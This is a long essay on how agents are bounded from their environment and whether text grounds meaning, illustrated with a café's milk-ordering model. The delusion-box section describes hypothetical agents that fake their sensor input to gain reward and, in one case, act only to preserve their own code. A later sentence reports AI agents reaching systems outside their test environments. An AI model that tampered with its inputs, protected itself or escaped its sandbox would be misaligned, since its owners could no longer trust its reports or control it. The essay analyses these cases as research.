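An agent that knows its own program can also have trouble comparing its options. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

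Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the 5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. The logician Martin Löb proved that anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

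Nobody would build a café model this way, and a language model offered the two bills easily takes the 10. The example matters because choosing the best action means comparing it with actions one won't take, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a satisfactory account of how a part of the world does that. They distinguish this from the engineering problem of building a learning system, so it is an argument against the engineering claim. But evolution produced agents like Emmy without such a theory, and training might too. With the missing theory, we could know beforehand when to trust the result.

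Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the channels from the mathematics altogether. In their model, the environment's own rules compute the agent. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of the agent's history up to step t − 1 is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The formula sums over every possible value of πₜ. The environment's rules give each possibility a probability ρ, u measures how good the history is, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The formula contains no separate actions or observations. The designer chooses only the initial program, up to some maximum length.

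Orseau and Ring describe a version on a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its goal is to protect a pattern inside the square, its "heart", from moving patterns that could destroy it. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and its boundary may blur or disappear. After the first few steps, πₜ may be only the window the designer uses to evaluate what happens.

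### Inputs that nobody listed

For many machines, fixed input and output channels are a good approximation. An essay on the pitfalls of the agent model gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. An engineer can treat signals from its bumper as observations and the turning of its two wheels as actions. Unlike a program playing a video game, the vacuum is inside the environment it acts on, but it runs the same program every time somebody switches it on. A cosmic ray or a worn memory cell could change that program, but probably not for a long time.

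The same essay warns that engineers who think of a robot as a decision procedure connected to sensors and motors may pay too little attention to those parts. A machine that models itself this way could also attribute its own faults to its surroundings. Suppose a worn wheel makes the vacuum turn 80 degrees whenever the program orders 90. If the program assumes that the wheels carry out its orders exactly, its map of a rectangular room will show corners that aren't square.

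Wear also differs from learning. The thermostat that learned from cold nights had one unchanging agent function because the cold nights were part of its history. A worn wheel changes what the vacuum does, but the wear doesn't appear anywhere in the list of bumps and wheel commands. We could restore a fixed mapping by adding the wheel's condition to the inputs, but someone would have to notice the wear first.

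*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that used an input their designers hadn't thought of. The goal was a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second without capacitors, which normally provide the timing. A program connected ten transistors through programmable switches, tested each circuit in hardware, and bred new circuits from the best ones. Because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, the scoring also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

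In 10 of 20 runs, the program found a circuit that came within 1 per cent of the target frequency. The researchers found that some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. These had apparently picked up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplified them. The signal was steady enough to score well during the 2-millisecond measurement. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the output voltage of many of these circuits rose when somebody held a hand nearby.

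Other circuits depended on their surroundings in less useful ways. Some worked only when connected to the oscilloscope that measured them, because current flowed through it to ground. Others stopped oscillating when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. After the researchers reloaded these circuits, they worked again whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order.

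An oscillator needs power but no incoming signal, so under the designers' boundary the circuit had nothing to observe. If we count the radio waves as observations, its behaviour fits the definition of an agent function again, and the descriptive claim still holds. But we could not have used a table based on the designers' list to predict what the circuit does in a room without computers.

Bird and Layzell add that a simulation could not have produced this result, because its programmer must specify in advance how each stimulus affects a sensor. For the same reason, a simulated café can test a model only against the influences that somebody included. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), by Bird, Layzell and two colleagues, discusses the radio and another system that constructed its own sensors, a device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Pask passed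 current through a dish of iron solution, in which metal threads grew and dissolved, and increased the current whenever the output improved. In about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

Engineers routinely guard against unwanted inputs with measures such as shielding a circuit and testing it in several rooms. Bird and Layzell note that tighter constraints make circuits easier to understand but less likely to have unconventional designs. These measures also help only against influences that somebody has noticed or guessed.

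### An agent that controls its own sensor

An agent's actions can also change the input channel. If the owner scores the café model by the number of cartons in each webcam frame, the model could ask the barista to tape a photograph of a full shelf in front of the lens. Every later frame would then earn the top score, even as the real shelf emptied.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), call any mechanism of this kind a *delusion box*. The agent's action has two parts. One acts on the world as usual, and the other is a program d that rewrites what the world sends back:

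observation = d(what the world sent)

At first, d changes nothing. Ring and Orseau then ask which kinds of ideal agent, modelled on AIXI, would change it. An agent that maximises reward would, once it was confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and let r̄ be its average reward without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent can't do better than a reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

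P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work yields 0.5 on average, the threshold is 67 per cent. If it yields 0.9, the threshold is 91 per cent, so an agent must be more certain before it cheats when honest work yields more.

Two other agents also use the box. One, whose goal is defined by its observations, writes the required observations itself if that is quicker than doing the work. The other, whose goal is to predict its observations correctly, replaces them with something monotonous. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box consistently, because its own program can't give it new information about the world. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reward-maximiser then behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because it receives the full reward as long as its code stays intact. They offer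 these results more as arguments than as rigorous theorems.

Bill Hibbard responds by defining the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The café model would estimate how many cartons of milk are really on the shelf and try to increase that number. Since it could predict that a photograph adds no milk, it would have no reason to ask for one. According to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, this needs an accurate model, but an agent without one will have simpler and more serious problems, just as somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. The designer must also identify which part of a learned model represents the milk, which may be hard in a large network.

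These agents are idealisations, but in 2026 developers reported that some of their AI agents had reached systems outside their test environments.

### Robots and steam engines without a central model

An engineer can fix a leaky boundary by redrawing it, but some philosophers and scientists object to the whole picture of an agent that takes in information, processes it and sends out behaviour. Lyon and Keijzer's *The Human Stain* places several of them in a second generation of cognitive science. This generation grew out of a crisis in the mid-1980s, when researchers turned back to neural networks, the brain and the environment.

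Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes dividing a robot into parallel layers, each of which connects perception directly to action. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things while another makes it wander, without a central model of the office. A historical survey with the same title quotes his later clarification that he never ruled out partial models of the world. His robots still turn sensor signals into motor commands, so they have agent functions. Brooks objects to a particular kind of agent program.

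He also thought AI research should be based on mobile robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni answered that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and much cheaper to experiment in. If Etzioni is right, a program that places orders over the internet is already acting in the world, and a camera or a body would only change which part of the world it can reach.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder went further in 1995 with an eighteenth-century example. Cotton mills needed steam engines to run at a constant speed even when the load or the steam pressure changed. A programmer might solve this with a routine that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates how far to move the steam valve, moves it, and repeats. James Watt instead used a governor, a vertical spindle turned by the engine, with two hinged arms each carrying a metal ball. As the spindle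 speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve.

If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, ω the spindle's speed, L the arm's length, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction at the hinge, the arm moves according to

θ″ = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/L) sin θ − r θ′

Here θ′ is the speed at which the angle changes, and θ″ is its acceleration. At a constant spindle speed, the arms settle at the angle where cos θ = g/(ω²L). For arms 40 centimetres long, this angle is about 40 degrees at 54 turns a minute, 52 degrees at 60 turns and 59 degrees at 66 turns.

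Suppose the spindle is turning 60 times a minute when the mill disconnects some of its looms. With less to drive, the engine speeds up. The arms rise above 52 degrees and narrow the valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. As it slows, the arms sink and the valve opens a little. The engine settles slightly above its old speed, because it now needs less steam and the valve stays narrower only while the arms stay higher.

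The speed and the arms' angle continuously affect each other. Van Gelder argued that no part of the governor measures something and passes the result to another part. He also argued that the arms don't represent the speed, partly because their angle lags behind whenever the speed is changing. He suggested that cognition might be more like the governor than the programmer's routine.

In 1998, William Bechtel replied that the angle of the governor's arms does stand for the engine's speed, since it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by someone who had long favoured van Gelder's argument, says that Bechtel may have changed the writer's mind. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac thinks that opponents of the computational view of cognition rely too much on such a simple device.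 He recommends comparing cognition to the MONIAC, a machine that modelled a national economy with flowing water. The MONIAC computes even though it changes as continuously as the governor does.

### Perception and input

The philosopher Susan Hurley called the standard picture of the mind a "classical sandwich", with perception and action as the bread and thought as the filling. She objected that it confuses perceiving with receiving input, and acting with producing output. If someone with paralysed eye muscles tries to look to the right, the scene seems to jump to the right. The image on the retina hasn't changed, so the attempt alone has altered what they perceive.

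The agent function can accommodate Hurley's criticism, because the history includes past actions as well as observations. But the criticism does count against treating a webcam as a source of perception. The webcam provides input, and how the café model interprets a frame may depend on what the model has just done or tried to do.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela rejected the idea that living things have inputs and outputs. In their view, a living thing is a network of processes that continually produces its own parts, including the membrane or skin that separates it from its surroundings. Outside events can disturb the network, but its own structure determines how it responds, so these events don't control it the way data control a program. They argued that inputs and outputs exist only for an observer who watches both the organism and its surroundings.

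They illustrated this with a man who has spent his whole life in a submarine. People on the shore admire how he avoids the reefs, but he knows nothing about reefs and only keeps his dial readings in certain relations to one another. A defender of the standard picture can rightly point out that the dials would be useless if they didn't vary with the reefs, but only somebody on the shore can know this.

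All of these cases allow the same reply, which is that whatever boundary one draws, something crosses it in each direction, so there is a mapping from one to the other. The steam engine has at least three:

| Boundary drawn around | Input | Output | The mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor | Spindle speed | Valve opening | Faster spindle, narrower valve |
| The engine without the governor | Valve opening, load, steam pressure | Speed | More steam or less load, higher speed |
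| Both together | Load, steam pressure | Speed | Nearly constant |

Each row is correct, so van Gelder's example doesn't refute the descriptive claim. His supporters can reply that the explanation then depends mostly on where the boundary is drawn. The last mapping includes the nearly constant speed but doesn't explain it. One can't tell from the first mapping that the speed will stay constant, and when the governor and engine are badly matched, it doesn't. Some nineteenth-century engines alternated between running too fast and too slow because better machining had reduced the friction that damped the governor's arms. To understand this, one has to study the governor and engine together.

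In the café, too, whether the shelf stays full depends on the model, the dairy and the barista. Someone who looks only at the model's mapping has decided in advance where to look for the cause of a shortage. Both sides can keep their views about what machines can do, but the dispute affects the engineering claim, which treats the model as the difficult part and everything outside it as connections.

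### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to find the boundary from a system's statistics rather than choose it. They use the *Markov blanket*, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. In a diagram of causes and effects, a variable's Markov blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know the variables in the blanket, no others help us predict the original variable.

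The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others apply this to organisms. Sensory states and active states form the blanket, and they separate the internal states from the external ones:

P(internal, external | blanket) = P(internal | blanket) × P(external | blanket)

In the café, the contents of the model's memory are internal, the milk on the shelf is external, and the frames and orders so far form the blanket. If we know all the frames and orders, we learn nothing more about the model's memory by counting the cartons by hand.

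Suppose the server loses some of its memory on hot days, when customers also buy more iced coffee. An empty shelf is then evidence of memory loss even if we know every frame and order, because heat can cause both. The frames and orders no longer form a blanket unless we add the temperature. We would likewise have had to add the radio waves in Bird and Layzell's laboratory.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticise the step from Pearl's idea to Friston's. They use "Pearl blanket" for a feature of a model that helps researchers make inferences, and "Friston blanket" for a supposed physical boundary between an organism and its world. The mathematics establishes only the Pearl blanket. Frames and orders form a tidy blanket in a diagram of the café that omits temperature, but not in one that includes it, and the formula can't determine which variables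 belong in the diagram. Treating the blanket as a real boundary requires further philosophical assumptions, which need their own defence. Having a blanket also doesn't single out agents, since every variable in such a diagram has one, including the number of cartons.

The owner can still test a proposed boundary. If she heats the server room while an employee keeps the frames the same, and the orders change, her list of inputs was incomplete. But she has to suspect that something matters before she can test it, and the engineers in Bird and Layzell's laboratory had no reason to suspect the soldering iron until it was switched off.

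## Whether sensory data add something that text cannot supply

The café's webcam can show how many cartons are on the shelf this morning, which no training text contains. But an employee could type in the same number, so this example alone doesn't show that images supply something text can't. The disagreement is about whether a model that learned language from text can know what "carton", "sour" or "leaking" stands for. Researchers call the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for *grounding*. Training on images might give the model something new if text can't provide grounding, but otherwise a camera mostly adds more of what text already provides.

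### Two arguments that text is not enough

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad stated the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, and the search never reaches anything else. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A symbol system follows rules that depend only on the shapes of its symbols.
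2. Defining symbols by other symbols never connects any of them to the things they stand for.
3. So if the symbols are to mean something to the system itself, and not just to people who read its output, some of them must get their meaning in another way.

Harnad proposed that symbols get their meaning through the senses. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, his system first forms an analogue copy of what reaches its sensors, then keeps only the features that distinguish one category from another. The names of these categories are its elementary symbols, which it combines to build all other expressions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse". Most of a vocabulary could therefore come from text, as long as the senses ground the rest. Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) still distinguishes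 direct grounding, through sensing and moving, from indirect grounding through words.

According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by rules, and he hoped to solve the grounding problem by combining such programs with neural networks. A language model is a neural network, but if it learns only from text, it still has only words explained by other words, as in a dictionary.

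The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, though it has never seen either island. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a new catapult for coconuts, it can reply that this is a great idea, because similar news got similar replies before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

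Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as a written sentence, and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system that learns only to predict text receives only the forms, so they conclude that it cannot learn this relation, however much text it receives.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* also predicts that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, which is easier to check. The bear no longer works as that test. Current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks because many people have written about both, whereas the octopus overheard only two people. A defender of the argument could reply that the test should use a situation nobody has described. The argument also covers fewer systems than it once did.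 The paper uses "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict strings of text, so its argument doesn't apply to a model that also learned from images or from the results of its own actions.

### Thought without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the case against language models as follows:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
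2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise. We can conceive of a *pure thinker*, a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images but can prove there are infinitely many prime numbers. He assumes that what we can conceive is possible unless something defeats the inference, such as a discovery that all thinking depends on the senses in some hidden way. He considers several theories that might imply such a dependence. It is plausible that some concepts depend on the senses, the body or the environment, but much less plausible that every concept does, including "two". He concludes that pure thinkers are possible and the second premise is false.

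Chalmers's argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that conceivability is a guide to possibility. It also doesn't settle whether training on text produces a thinker, and Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think. He expects that a human born without any working senses, including bodily ones, would never develop the ability to think, so his case rests on imagined beings.

His account of what pure thinkers would lack is more useful for the café case. They could have concepts from logic and mathematics, and the concept of a cause. If they could also read and write, they could think about Barack Obama, because the name would reach them through a chain of speakers that starts with Obama. But they could not fully grasp "dancing" or "red", though they could know how red relates to other colours without knowing what it looks like. They also would not know how to ride a bicycle.

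Chalmers suspects that training only on text limits performance less than one might expect. He cites experiments by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained only on text arranged colours and spatial directions in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. He also notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without image training scored about the same on law exams and similar tests. But law exams are a poor guide to performance on physical tasks, such as those involving a milk shelf, because everything an exam candidate needs is in the text.

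### Counting the bytes

LeCun argues that text is too small a source of data. In early 2024, he compared how much data a four-year-old has seen with how much a large language model has read, and he later repeated the comparison with different figures. Both versions assume that the child was awake for 16,000 hours, about 11 a day, and that two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain.

| | Early 2024 | Later talks |
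|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second in each fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes the child has seen | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^14 |
| Tokens in the training text | 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Bytes in the training text | 2 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^13 |
| Child's bytes divided by the model's | 58 | 1.3 |

In the first column, for example, the child's total is

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

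The estimate of waking hours is reasonable. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that young children are awake half the time, which would give about 17,500 hours in four years. The lower rate per fibre is probably closer to the truth, because Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 bytes per fibre. But at the lower rate, the child has received hardly more data than the model, so LeCun's later version can show at most that language models need a different kind of data, not more of it.

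Raw bytes are also a poor measure of what anyone can learn. The cheap camera described earlier produces about 28 million bytes a second before compression. After 16 months of filming the milk shelf day and night, it would have produced more data than even the larger figure for the child, and almost every frame would show the same shelf. LeCun has replied that redundancy is useful, because a network can learn to predict a missing part of a scene only if the rest contains clues about it. He is right, and V-JEPA 2 learned from video this way. But it means that the amount of data doesn't measure how much there is to learn from it, for video or for text.

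People born blind are a harder problem for the comparison, because they receive none of these visual bytes yet learn to speak and reason normally. The nerves from both ears contain only about 60,000 fibres, so hearing can't make up the difference in bytes. Some studies find that blind people's concepts of colour resemble sighted people's. Blind children don't make up for the lack of sight by hearing more language either. By the estimates that Vong and colleagues cite, a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, which over four years is roughly a millionth of the text in LeCun's later figure.

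Blind children, however, touch things, move around and find out what happens, so their learning doesn't show that text is enough. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, had touch, taste and smell. These cases are evidence that no single sense is necessary and that people learn far more from each word than language models do. But we can't tell from them how much of this learning comes from the remaining senses, how much from acting and how much from an inherited brain.

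### Comparing models with people's ratings

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what text leaves out. They used two existing collections of ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words by how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are, among other qualities. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience each thing through six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. A participant might rate how strongly they experience "flower" by smelling, or by using the torso.

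The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions and analysed about 4,400 words that appear in both collections. They had to change "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience" because the models kept answering that they had no bodies. The table shows the number of dimensions on which there was no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

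| Model | Trained on images | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also compared how people and models arrange words across several dimensions together, for instance whether they place "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the two GPT models, the average correlation with individual people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. The researchers suggest that people rarely describe their movements in writing, or that concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

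The effect of images is harder to determine. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions that people's ratings link closely to vision, and the strength of this link accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounts for 26 per cent. These results are what one would expect if images helped, but the models also differed in other ways that the companies keep secret. Agreement with people about taste also rose, from 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 below for GPT-4. Images don't contain tastes, so something else must explain at least part of the improvement.

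Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take to confirm that language models still struggle with the senses and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so its result also suggests that better training on text can supply much of what images seemed to add. The main tests used models from 2023, and the gap may be smaller now. The ratings also measure knowledge about human experience rather than skill, so a model could correctly rate how much people use their hands to carry milk and still be unable to guide a robot's hand to a carton.

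### Words from one child's camera

Vong and colleagues asked how much sensory data a program needs to connect words with things. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours in that period and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, such as "you want to pour that in the bucket?"

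One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less similar otherwise. In the test, the program received a word and had to pick the matching picture out of four.

| Program | Scenes from the child's video | New objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|
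| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with text | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The shuffled version received the same frames and words, but without information about which words went with which frames, and it performed barely above chance. With that information, a fairly simple program learned many common nouns from ten to a hundred examples each. This weakens the view that grounding is a conceptual barrier, at least for the names of visible things. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) reports similar results with recordings from several children and with different kinds of network.

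The program mistakenly associated "hand" with sand, because adults mostly mentioned the child's hand while the child was playing in the sandpit. CLIP's near-perfect score on the white backgrounds shows that a program can learn much more from a large collection of pictures. The program trained on the child's recordings also benefited from the child's actions, since the child decided where to look and what to pick up. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that a program learning from recordings misses other benefits of acting, and that still frames probably make verbs harder to learn.

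### Whether text and images lead to the same place

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that capable models converge on the same way of representing the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality. If models trained on text and models trained on images did represent the world in the same way, a few paired examples might be enough to ground everything a language model has learned, just as two unlabeled maps of the same city are easy to match once someone has identified a few landmarks.

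Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that a vision model treated as most similar to its picture, and the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to its caption. The score is the share of pairs that appear in both lists. More capable language models had higher scores, even though they had never received a picture.

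*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger collections. With 1,024 pairs, one vision model and one language model shared on average 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million pairs, they shared only 0.08, although pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 3.5 and 6.2. In a small collection, both models may match a car to the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of each collection, agreement stayed stable as the collections grew. The models therefore agree about broad categories but not fine detail.

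Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length until captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between different vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences, but only 51 to 58 per cent on a measure that compares all the distances between items. This gap doesn't prove that the missing details are absent from text, because a language model may encode a car's pose from its caption and still give more weight to its make.

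Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, defend part of the original claim. Koepke and colleagues had found that agreement no longer rises as expected among recent language models that do better on reasoning tests. Herbst and colleagues found that it still rises with scores on a general knowledge test if the captions are accurate and informative (a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions). The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the good captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models shared more than three of their ten neighbours. That is more than the picture and text halves of CLIP share, but fewer than the five or so shared by pairs of models of the same kind.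 These tests also used about a thousand pairs at a time, so they concern the same broad agreement and don't contradict the results from larger collections.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't establish that either model represents the world, because both might reflect the same accidental correlations. Harnad could say the same of two dictionaries with matching cross-references. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) partly answers this objection. For each word, the experimenters found the direction inside a text-only model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used a subset of the words to find a rotation that aligns these directions with those in a model that processes images. When they added a rotated direction to the second model's activations for one region of an image, its output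 described the corresponding object there. Information learned from text alone therefore changed how the second model described an image, and a subset of the words was enough to align the two models.

### What this leaves for the camera

A model can learn from text that festivals bring customers, that nobody wants sour milk and that an angry barista may quit. Text is a good source of this kind of social, emotional and abstract knowledge, and of the broad categories people sort things into. It is a weaker source of fine detail about how things look, and the weakest source of knowledge about how the body moves and how objects feel to handle.

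Adding images closes part of this gap. A model can learn to connect words to visible things from surprisingly little data, and the café model needs that connection to find cartons in a frame. But the evidence that images improve a model's knowledge beyond the visual is mixed, since better text training may achieve much of the same. Images also don't record how firmly to hold a leaking carton. A model has to learn that from recorded movements, from touch or by trying it. If the model only orders milk, a barista can hold the carton, and the more immediate problem is whether the leak is still visible in the webcam data the model receives.

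## From camera to model

Suppose the café owner has bought a better webcam and streams its video to Gemini, Google's family of models. One of the four cartons is cracked, and a thin line of milk is running down its white side. The image goes through several steps between the lens and the model's answer, and any of them could remove the visible trace of the leak.

### The path of a single frame

The camera produces 30 frames a second. For each frame, its sensor collects light for perhaps a sixtieth of a second and turns it into three colour values per pixel. The frame shows only the side of the carton that faces the camera, and fast-moving objects are blurred.

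Software then discards 29 of the 30 frames captured each second. According to the developer instructions in *Send audio and video streams*, Gemini's Live API, a service for continuous sound and video, accepts one still image a second and works best with images of 768 by 768 pixels. Losing the other frames doesn't matter for a leak that lasts all morning.

The owner's computer compresses the remaining frame as a JPEG file. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores gradual changes within each block more precisely than fine detail, because people rarely notice errors in fine detail. A raw frame of this size has about 14 million bits, and JPEG usually reduces that by a factor of ten or more. Strong compression can remove details such as a faint white line on a white carton.

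Google's servers turn the picture into tokens. Usually, software cuts the image into square patches, a design Google researchers introduced in 2020. A network turns each patch into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list in light of the others, so the numbers for a patch of wet shelf can also reflect the carton above it. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, lists 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution. If the tokens divide the frame evenly, each covers a square about 48 pixels wide at the higher setting and about 95 pixels wide at the lower. A carton 90 pixels wide spans about two tokens at the higher setting and one at the lower.

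If each token is a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers, 258 tokens can hold about 17 million bits, more than the raw frame. What the tokens leave out therefore depends mainly on training. The network has learned to keep whatever helped with its training examples, and few of those are likely to have depended on a streak of milk.

The tokens then enter the *context window*, the limited amount of text, images and sound that a model can process at once. The window also holds the earlier frames, the owner's instructions and the model's own messages. The model weights each token when it works out its answer, and a faint detail may get too little weight to affect that answer.

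The last loss of information occurs in the output. If the owner asks how many cartons there are, the model answers "four" and omits the leak, even if every earlier step preserved it. To find the step that failed, the owner can repeat the test with an enlarged picture of the cracked carton. If the model now reports the leak, the problem was the resolution or the compression, and she can fix it by moving the camera closer.

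### A day of video

The same figures give the cost of watching the shelf. Google Cloud lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, at $0.75 per million input tokens until the end of 2026 and $1.50 after that. With one frame a second at the higher resolution, the owner pays for

258 × 3,600 = 928,800 tokens per hour

928,800 × 24 ≈ 22.3 million tokens per day

22.3 × $0.75 ≈ $16.72 per day

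The table compares this with two cheaper settings. The last column gives the time it takes to fill a window of one million tokens.

| Frames sent | Tokens per hour | Price per day | Window full after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a second, 258 tokens each | 928,800 | $16.72 | 65 minutes |
| One a second, 66 tokens each | 237,600 | $4.28 | 4.2 hours |
| One a minute, 258 tokens each | 15,480 | $0.28 | 2.7 days |

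These prices cover only pictures, not sound or the model's replies, and assume the owner sends each frame once. Sending the camera's full 30 frames a second at the higher resolution would cost about $500 a day and fill the window in just over two minutes.

A live connection has a smaller window. Firebase's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, from Google's platform for app developers, gives a limit of 128,000 tokens and rates of 258 tokens a second for video and 25 for sound. At those rates, the window should last about seven and a half minutes for video with sound and 85 minutes for sound alone, but the stated limits are 2 minutes and 15 minutes. Something besides the token rates must therefore restrict the sessions. Firebase's *Limits and specs* adds that each connection ends after about 10 minutes, although a program can resume the session. According to Google's *Session management with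 Live API*, a session can continue indefinitely if the developer turns on context window compression. The owner can therefore leave the camera on all day, but by the afternoon the model no longer has the morning's frames in full.

Google Cloud charges $1.00 per million tokens of live video, and it charges for everything in the window at every *turn*, meaning one input and the model's response. If the window holds 100,000 tokens of video and the model reports once a minute, the owner pays for 144 million tokens a day, or $144. If Google charged for each frame only once, the owner would pay about $22 a day. In the forum post *Gemini Live 2.5 token counting*, a developer using an earlier version reported sending about 1 million video tokens an hour and paying for about 9 million.

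Cost is an engineering barrier, as defined earlier, and a low one for a milk shelf. One frame a minute costs 28 cents a day and is enough to count cartons. But the owner can choose this setting only because she knows that cartons rarely come and go within a minute.

### A dropped glass

A glass that slides off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor after

√(2 × 0.9 / 9.81) ≈ 0.43 seconds

If a glass takes 0.43 seconds to fall from a counter, a video sampled at one frame a second has a 43 per cent chance of showing it in the air, and it can't show this in more than one frame. The model usually receives a picture of the glass on the counter and then one of pieces on the floor. It can infer that the glass fell, but if a customer's sleeve touched the glass for a tenth of a second, there is a 90 per cent chance that no frame shows the contact. At 30 frames a second, about 13 frames would show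 the fall and three would show the contact.

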